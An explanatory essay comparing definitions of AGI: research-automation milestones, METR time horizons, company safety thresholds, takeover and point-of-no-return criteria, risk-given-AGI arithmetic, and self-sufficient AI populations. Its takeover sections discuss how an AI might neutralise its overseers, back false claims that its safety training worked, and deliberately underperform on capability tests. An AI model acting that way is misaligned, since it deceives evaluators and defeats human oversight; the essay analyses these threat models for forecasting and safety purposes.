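Forecasters use several milestones for automating AI research. *AI 2027* uses "superhuman coder" for an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The AI Futures Project now mostly uses "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than give it up. The choice is hypothetical. A company with an automated coder might keep all its engineers, because people and AI together could still do better than AI alone.

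An automated researcher also has to choose which questions to study, design experiments and interpret the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places its "superhuman AI researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. OpenAI sets a lower standard in *Research acceleration* (2026), where its goal is an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision.

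Karnofsky's term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", extends the idea to every field of science and technology. It covers all the human activities needed to speed up progress, much like the first route in his earlier definition of transformative AI. PASTA is a much broader milestone than an automated AI researcher, because an AI that can improve training code may lack the knowledge to grow cells or test jet engines.

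The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project use the term TED-AI, or "top-expert-dominating AI", for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These include tasks that science does not need, such as arguing a case in court. TED-AI usually comes last in the list, but PASTA could be harder in one respect, because much of science involves physical experiments.

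| Milestone | What AI can do | What may still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company's programming | Choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Automated researcher | AI research | Other sciences and most other jobs |
| PASTA | All the human work behind scientific and technological progress | Work unrelated to science or technology |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than top experts | Physical work |

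### Share, speed and replacement

People often confuse three measures of progress towards these milestones: what share of research tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up research, and whether it could replace every human researcher.

Research can have the same kind of bottleneck as the economy. If AI instantly does 90% of the work on a 100-day project, but people must still do the other 10%, the project takes 10 days, so research runs at most ten times faster. If AI does its 90% ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is only 5.3. In general, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s), where p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster it does that share.

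In this example, AI does nine-tenths of the work and makes research ten times faster, but it could never finish a project without the researchers. The company would therefore rather keep its people than its AI, and the AI would not count as an automated researcher. Conversely, AI that could replace every researcher would make research only twice as fast if half the time on each project were spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

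Most of OpenAI's figures measure shares of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. These percentages cover only the tasks that people gave to agents, not all of OpenAI's research. Similarly, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number of workdays OpenAI delegates to agents shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

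The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

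Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's central figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. By the formula above, AI could achieve this by making 41% of the work instant, so people could still be doing most of the research. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of research automation start from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this metric to express AI's abilities in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than the expert.

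To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the average time of the successful attempts as the human time. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits the curve P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b) to the results. P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

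Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year to 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

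A 50% success rate does not show how well a model does when failure has serious consequences. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task of 6 hours 45 minutes, but it has a 99% chance only on tasks of 16 minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

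GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed third. For a company that wants to automate research, the tasks the model never completes matter more than its average success rate.

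The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Estimates are also noisy when a model can do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model with a horizon of about 12 hours.

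A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while real research is messier. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would finish sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

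METR's November study included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a model can have a very long time horizon on coding tasks and still be far from an automated researcher.

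Even for coding, nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. By August the group doubted that any finite horizon clearly corresponded to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They track the speed-up minus one, so if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, doubling the extra 0.5 three times would bring them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their speed without AI.

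### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have their own definitions of research automation in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they need as models become more capable. The companies worry that AI-driven research could produce dangerous abilities, including the ability to take over, before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's threshold is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and the company compares its estimates with a doubling of the usual pace. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

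METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the available measurements cannot reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Anthropic has to act on the threshold and also holds most of the evidence about whether it has been crossed.

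Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, AI reaches the "high" threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

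By the formula above, AI must do at least 80% of the work to make research five times as fast, and at least half to make it twice as fast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions about slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Automating half of the research would double its speed only if AI did that half instantly. If AI did it three times as fast as people, research would be 1.5 times as fast, so the 50% trigger could be met well before Anthropic's.

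OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its own milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so OpenAI can meet it even though its agents fail at more than half of the delegated tasks that take two to four hours.

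### When research ability runs ahead

An AI could automate AI research and still fail at most other work. Programming and mathematics are unusually easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in these areas and warns that this speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. AI researchers are also a tiny part of the workforce, so a system that replaced all of them but could not run a school, sell a house or care for a patient would fall far short of the Charter's definition of AGI.

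The usual reply is that the missing abilities matter little if they soon follow. Automated researchers could look for ways to give AI better memory, or design the robots it needs for physical work. Anyone preparing for AGI would then be wise to watch for the automated researcher, because waiting until AI could do every job would leave too little time.

This is a good reason to watch research automation closely, but a weaker reason to call it AGI, because the reply depends on a forecast. If AI needed another 15 years to learn the remaining work at today's pace, and automated research made progress two to three times faster, as Davidson expects even without an explosion, the gap would still last 5 to 7.5 years. A three-year gap would shrink to 12 to 18 months. Some delays might not shrink at all, such as the time it takes to observe whether a treatment works.

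The length of time between automating AI research and automating other cognitive work also affects how people compare forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts well-known forecasters' predictions on one chart under a shared definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this definition fits some of the predictions only loosely. Including a date for automated AI research on such a chart does little harm if the rest of cognitive work follows within months, but if it takes a decade, the chart makes forecasters appear to agree when they are predicting different events.

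## Being able to take over or kill everyone

An AI company that had automated its own research might soon have systems that nobody could control. Some people define AGI by that danger. In online debates about AI risk, "AGI" often means a machine that could wipe out humanity. Others in those debates use it to mean a machine that can reason about many kinds of problems and learn new things. GPT-4 more or less fit the second description in 2023, but it could not have wiped out humanity.

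### Extinction, misuse and takeover

A more careful version counts any software that could cause human extinction even if people tried to prevent it. This excludes programs that are dangerous only if nobody tries to stop them, but it still includes some narrow programs. One critic imagined a rocket's flight-control program that finds a large asteroid and steers it into the Earth. Such a program might kill everyone, but it could not write a letter or add up a bill, and hardly anyone would call it AGI. The critic also pointed out that killing everyone is much easier than killing everyone and then continuing to operate without them, which only self-sufficient AI could do.

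A broader version counts AI that would threaten humanity's survival or future if someone misused it or if its goals were wrong. Including misuse makes the threshold depend on the user as well as the AI. An AI that helped a skilled biologist make a deadly virus might qualify, even if it would be harmless when used by someone without a laboratory.

Other people are more concerned with control than with death. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, defined takeover in a November 2026 lecture that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon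 afterwards, but his definition does not require any deaths. "Takeover-capable AI" is AI that could disempower or kill humanity if it tried.

### The point of no return

People who forecast an AI takeover usually mean the day when AI systems are firmly in political control. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that they should forecast an earlier date, the "point of no return", when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly says of climate change that the damage may come long after the last chance to prevent it.

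Kokotajlo describes three ways this could happen. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rival developers will release their own before anyone can talk them out of it. The machines might need several more years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down, while their abilities improve much faster than methods for keeping them safe. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

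By most other definitions, AGI might not exist yet in the last two cases. Kokotajlo offers the point of no return as a better date for planning, not as a definition of AGI. As a definition, it would allow AGI to arrive without any change in the machines. For example, he mentions that the people working on AI risk might "have fallen apart as a community", and if they lost their influence as a result, AGI would count as having arrived.

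The point of no return may also lack a precise date. Kokotajlo allows that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. One critic thinks gradual loss is the normal case and that Kokotajlo treats it as an afterthought. If people's ability to reduce the risk fell by 20% a year, they would lose half of it in about three years and nine-tenths in about ten. The point of no return would therefore come about seven years later if it were defined as losing nine-tenths rather than half. Nobody could measure that ability well enough to identify either date.

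### The Future Fund's prize rule

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency company FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its beliefs about AI. Its definition of AGI was mainly economic. AGI would count as developed once AI systems had powered a transformation as profound as the one that would occur if, for every job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The fund added that causing human extinction, or drastically limiting humanity's potential, "automatically counts", since these might not show up as rapid GDP growth.

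Without this rule, an AI that killed everyone before economic growth accelerated would not have counted as AGI, so an estimate of the danger from AGI would have left out one of the worst outcomes.

A reader objected that the rule also covered narrow tools. If a person used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, AGI would have arrived, even though the AI might have been good only at biology. The reply was that this case would not count, but that an AI probably would count if it formed the intention itself, then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet match the economic output of a fully automated workforce. This answers the objection by making autonomy part of the definition. It also makes the verdict depend on who directed the attack, which could not be investigated because everyone would be dead.

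The rule could change the answer to the fund's prize question. The fund gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. AI transforms the economy in 60 of them, and four of those 60 end in such a catastrophe. In six others, the catastrophe comes before any economic transformation. Under the economic definition alone, the risk given AGI is 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%, which is low enough for the prize. Under the fund's rule, it is (4 + 6) ÷ (60 + 6), or 15%, the same as the fund's existing estimate.

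FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. It defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about human cost or less, and it asked about catastrophe in a separate question. The word "strategically" covers skills that could matter in a struggle for power, such as military planning, but the definition doesn't require any AI to use them against people.

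### Whether AI could, or whether it did

Catastrophe-based criteria count AGI as having arrived either once AI could take over or kill everyone (the capability version) or only once it has done so (the event version). People often conflate the two. The Future Fund's extra rule was an event version, while "a machine capable of wiping out humanity" is a capability version.

The event version makes safe AGI impossible by definition. If a company built a machine that surpassed every human at every task but never harmed anyone, AGI would still not have arrived. An event version can still be useful as an extra clause in an economic definition, as in the Future Fund's contest, but on its own it describes what AI has done to people, which is a poor measure of what AI can do.

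If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge whether it had met this definition. Survivors of a takeover could judge, but the systems in charge might control what they could publish. Even a reliable verdict would come too late for anyone who wanted to use AGI's arrival as a signal to act.

The capability version avoids these problems, because an AI could have the power to take over and never use it. But nobody can test for that power directly, because a full test would be an attempted takeover, which would be catastrophic if it succeeded. Evaluators can test separate skills, such as breaking into computer networks or persuading people, but they then have to judge whether an AI with those skills could take over while people fought back. An AI that intended to take over would also have a reason to do badly on the tests.

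Whether an AI meets this criterion also depends on the world's defences. Under one version, an AI qualifies if it would have a better than 25% chance of taking over if it tried. Suppose it would have to get past three independent barriers, such as the security of its developer's computers, the banks and the armed forces, and has a 70% chance with each. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so it qualifies. If the banks then improve their security and the AI's chance with them falls to 50%, its overall chance drops to 24.5%, and the same AI no longer counts as AGI.

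Some of the world's defences will be AI systems, so the 25% version assumes that nobody else has access to powerful AI. One critic replied that current AI might already qualify on that assumption, because a country whose rivals could never build powerful AI would have an enormous advantage and plenty of time to develop better systems before making its attempt. Whether an AI qualified would then depend mainly on the country's hypothetical monopoly.

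Under an alternative definition, an AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions in human institutions over a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. An AI that had escaped inside its developer's network would not count if outsiders could still stop it by forcing the company to tighten its security. This definition is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return and is more useful to governments, because it concerns whether they still have time to act. Applying it still requires judging which interventions are plausible and whether delaying a takeover counts as preventing it.

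### Takeover before growth

People who prefer a catastrophe-based criterion can accept that it is hard to test and still argue that it marks the right threshold. People can find and correct mistakes in how they trained AI while it is too weak to take over, but once it is strong enough, the first serious mistake may be permanent. Wiblin summarises Toby Ord's forecast for AI that could take over the world, which represents the deadline for alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Ord's median date is 2038, but he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. His milestone also includes at least doubling scientific progress, which might happen at a different time.

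A growth test is much easier to apply, but AI may pass it too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world GDP speeds up. Better AI would cause both, but each depends on a particular set of abilities and follows them after some delay. They would coincide only if the two sets of abilities appeared at about the same time and the two delays were about equally long. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects this needs to argue for it.

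Political or military skill could be easier to develop than everything needed to speed up a whole economy, so an AI might be able to take over first. Cost could have the same effect, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run could be worth the money as the secret strategist of a political faction, but nobody would use it to replace office workers. Kokotajlo also imagines a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is 400 times the Future Fund's limit of $25 an hour, so this AI could fail the fund's wage test and still outmanoeuvre its opponents, which is the kind of outcome the fund's extinction rule was meant to cover.

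The delays may differ even more. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Wars are often quicker. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Suppose AI that could transform the economy appears in 2028 but takes eight years to spread. If AI that could take over appears in 2031 and needs one year, the point of no return would come by 2032 and the growth in 2036, even though the economic abilities came first.

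Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. These are one writer's estimates, but they imply that growth statistics could lag AI capability by a decade.

One objection is that a takeover also needs industry, because armies need fuel, weapons and factories. AI would then have to transform production before it could win, and growth would provide some warning. Kokotajlo answers that an AI would not have to start with an army. It would only have to neutralise the people who might stop it, whom he described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. For example, if the safety method used to train an AI had failed, the AI could support the many respected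 people who were already insisting that the method had worked. This answer is weaker now that governments and the general public discuss AI risk, although a larger opposition can still be divided or misled.

Kokotajlo also describes several routes to disaster that don't require conquest. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so it never boosts the economy. Research tools might improve so fast that something dangerous exists before earlier, more useful inventions reach the market. An existential catastrophe may also be easier to cause than an economic boom. In 2020, Kokotajlo estimated that dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

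Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850. In his view, people elsewhere had passed their point of no return before growth became unusual. The case shows that power can shift before growth accelerates, but it is weaker evidence about speed, since the process took about two centuries and epidemics did much of the damage in the Americas.

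Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and says that his arguments are not conclusive. The point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. His arguments therefore don't show that a takeover will come first, but they are enough for his case against GDP as a measure of AI timelines, because growth may speed up years too late to serve as a warning.

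### Risk "given AGI"

The choice between these criteria greatly affects statements such as "there is a 15% risk of catastrophe if we build AGI". Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will have passed a test of cognitive abilities by 2035, and a 30% chance that takeover-capable AI, which would also pass the test, will exist by then. The forecaster also estimates that if takeover-capable AI arrives, there is a 40% chance it will have caused a catastrophe by 2035, and assumes that no weaker AI could cause one.

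The overall chance of catastrophe is 30% × 40%, or 12%. To get the risk given AGI, the forecaster divides this by the chance of AGI, which depends on the definition.

| Meaning of "AGI" | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Risk of catastrophe given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that passes the cognitive test | 80% | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% | 12% |
| AI that could take over | 30% | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% | 12% |
| AI that has caused the catastrophe | 12% | 12 ÷ 12 = 100% | 12% |

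Every row describes the same person's views, and the overall risk is always 12%. Someone who heard only the risk given AGI might think the rows described an optimist, a pessimist and a fanatic.

People make serious errors when they take the two probabilities from different rows. A journalist might multiply an 80% chance of AGI, from a forecaster who defines AGI by the cognitive test, by a 40% risk given AGI, from one who defines it by takeover capability. The result is 32%, almost three times the true figure of 12%. The opposite mix gives 30% × 15%, or 4.5%.

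The definition also affects how safety progress shows up in risk estimates. If better safeguards halve the danger from takeover-capable AI, the overall risk falls from 12% to 6%. The risk given AGI falls from 15% to 7.5% under the cognitive definition and from 40% to 20% under the takeover definition. Under the event definition, the risk given AGI stays at 100%, and the chance of AGI falls from 12% to 6% instead.

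### Metaculus's 1% and Christiano's coin flip

Two forecasts appear to contradict each other. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 168 people collectively gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Christiano began his November 2026 lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

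Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He said at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A week after the first lecture, he gave more figures on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (transcript in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

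At a steady 10% a year, the risk over three years would be 27%, well below a coin flip. The figures are compatible because the coin flip assumes development at full speed, and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Patel describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. On that estimate, a definition of AGI that requires AI to be able to cause a catastrophe is far more likely to be met within the year than one that requires the catastrophe to happen.

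The Metaculus forecast and Christiano's warning differ in almost every respect that matters.

| | Metaculus | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction | AI takeover, with or without survivors |
| Period | Five years, starting when AGI arrives | Three years from November 2026 |
| Assumption | AGI has arrived | Development at full speed |
| Estimate | 1% | About 50% |
| Source | 168 forecasters | One researcher |

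The periods may not overlap. Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system, which the site defines by a checklist of tests, in November 2030, a year after Christiano's three years end. If AI took over in 2028, before anyone had announced that a system had passed the checklist, Christiano's warning would have come true before Metaculus's five years began.

The figures also describe different events, takeover and extinction. If they covered the same period and were both right, at most one takeover in 50 could end in extinction. That is possible, since Christiano says only that many people would probably die, but it is hard to believe that people who gave takeover a 50% chance would give extinction only 1%. Most of the Metaculus forecasters probably do think a takeover much less likely than Christiano does, but we cannot tell from their extinction figure how much less likely.

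The 1% median is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Forecasters can receive a score only if humans survive, so someone who believes the chance of extinction is 20% but cares only about their score does best by entering a figure close to zero. A median can also hide a large minority with a very different view. If 85 of the 168 forecasters answered 1% and the other 83 answered 50%, the unweighted median would still be 1%.

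*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is due to close in January 2036, so if AGI arrives after January 2031, the five years will end after the question closes. Its forecast was 2% when it had 142 forecasters and later fell to 1%. That halved the apparent risk, but a difference of one percentage point means little on a question like this.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) forecasts a population of 8.79 billion five years after AGI. This forecast isn't evidence that people will survive, because, unless stated otherwise, the questions are conditional on AGI not causing extinction.

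The organiser was much more pessimistic than the crowd, giving a "p(doom)", or probability of disaster, of about 60% in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a post announcing the series. The organiser also advises readers to examine how forecasters reason about certain long-term questions before giving their predictions much weight. The 60% comes with no date and no definition of doom, so it cannot be compared with the 1% either. A fair comparison with Christiano would need forecasts of whether AI systems will control the world by November 2029 if development continues at full speed, whether or not anyone has announced AGI by then.

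## Being able to survive without humans

An AI that took over the world might still depend on people to run its power stations. Some writers therefore set the threshold at the ability to survive without people, which AI could reach later than the ability to take over.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a definition of this kind on the social network X. According to Coinlive, he counts an AI as AGI if it could carry on civilization by itself after every human suddenly disappeared and it was given robot bodies. In ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, another English version of the post, he admits that this is very hard to measure. But he thinks it captures the difference many people feel between AGI and the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input. He reserves "superintelligence" for AI that human help can no longer make more productive,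 as has happened in chess.

Buterin gives the AI robot bodies as part of the thought experiment, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has built them. He doesn't say how many there are or how good their hands are, though an AI with a billion excellent robots would have a much easier task than one with ten thousand clumsy ones.

### A population with its own factories

Cotra's milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them. The AIs have to supply their own robots, and if every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. Cotra doesn't present this as a definition of AGI, a term she tries to avoid because people so easily weaken its meaning.

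Buterin's definition requires only capability, while Cotra's also requires deployment. In her example, AI could run every part of its own supply chain, but people still build and maintain the power plants. If all the people died, the AIs might not be able to make robots quickly enough to save the electricity grid. These AIs would pass Buterin's test, which assumes they have robots, but would probably fail Cotra's, although she allows that they might find a creative way to survive.

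Cotra's milestone is less demanding in another respect, because the AIs have to sustain only themselves. They would not need farms, schools or hospitals, so they could meet her criterion without carrying on much of what Buterin presumably means by civilization. They could also be worse than people at nearly everything, as long as their population survived and grew. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, requires AI to outperform humans.

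### Keeping the machines running

To keep running, the AIs would first need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To increase their numbers, the AIs could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would need more hardware. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter in which Cotra published her proposal, describes how robots might mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and then build new data centres and power plants.

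The AIs would also have to make the lithography machines, the mining equipment and the robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. A more plausible replicator is a group of factories, some of which make parts for the machines in others. If the AIs couldn't make one essential part, all the factories could eventually stop. If they could make everything except chips, and a tenth of their working chips failed each year, they would lose half their chips within seven years and nine-tenths within 22.

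To continue indefinitely, an AI population would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran out. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the Sun that can damage electricity grids. Cotra expects all this to require science and technology far beyond what humans have achieved. The word "indefinitely" therefore makes the criterion very strict. A population that could last only 200 years on known deposits would fail, although the difference hardly matters to anyone alive today.

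Yamakawa's earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without humans, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and communication between machines. Yamakawa concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on difficulty ratings that Yamakawa obtained by asking language models.

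### What robots could do in 2026

AI is closest to independence in improving its own software. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra says she would not be totally shocked if AI agents could already keep AI research going without people, even if slowly. But her best guess is that they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks.

In factories, robots do well at single, repetitive tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate on one type of product and one fabric. In a trial at an electronics manufacturer, another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Both figures come from the companies. Aitu's general manager says humanoid robots still cannot run an entire production flow without people.

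Repair work is less predictable. A robot sent to fix a damaged power line can't rely on everything being in its usual place, so tests in unfamiliar surroundings are more relevant than results from a production line. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports such a test by the robot maker Figure. Its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, so better data can help a great deal. But robots that fail nearly half of their household trials are a long way from maintaining a power station alone.

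Robots are also scarce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need roughly 40,000 to 120,000 human workers, not counting those who make the parts.

Nobody has established how much of the supply chain from mine to data centre already runs without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

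### Why Cotra expects it within ten years

Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and she chose this milestone because of its connection to human extinction. If AIs with goals of their own killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would soon break down, so an AI that wanted to survive would have to wait.

This does not rule out an earlier extinction, because an AI might not care about its own survival or might wrongly believe it could survive without humans.

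Cotra also wanted a milestone that was hard to misread. In her experience, people lose interest when they read phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", and they interpret them very differently. "Takeover" is also confusing because people disagree about what counts. It is easier to picture a world in which everyone has died and the machines carry on.

In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She suspected that many people who say AGI already exists would find this forecast crazy. She sees that as an advantage, because a shared belief that "we have AGI" can hide a profound disagreement about the next decade.

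Her forecast depends on AI being deployed soon after it becomes capable. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is not heavily regulated, its companies are keen to adopt new technology, and they could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. Earlier AI systems would already have automated much of the work, so the last step would be small.

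Estimates of robot production suggest that a couple of years is optimistic. Suppose the AI industry's supply chain employs 30 million people, and each robot replaces three of them by working day and night. The supply chain would then need 10 million robots. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At those rates, building 10 million more would take between one and seven years. The total delay after the surge would be about four to ten years, or somewhat less if robots built before the end of 2030 count.

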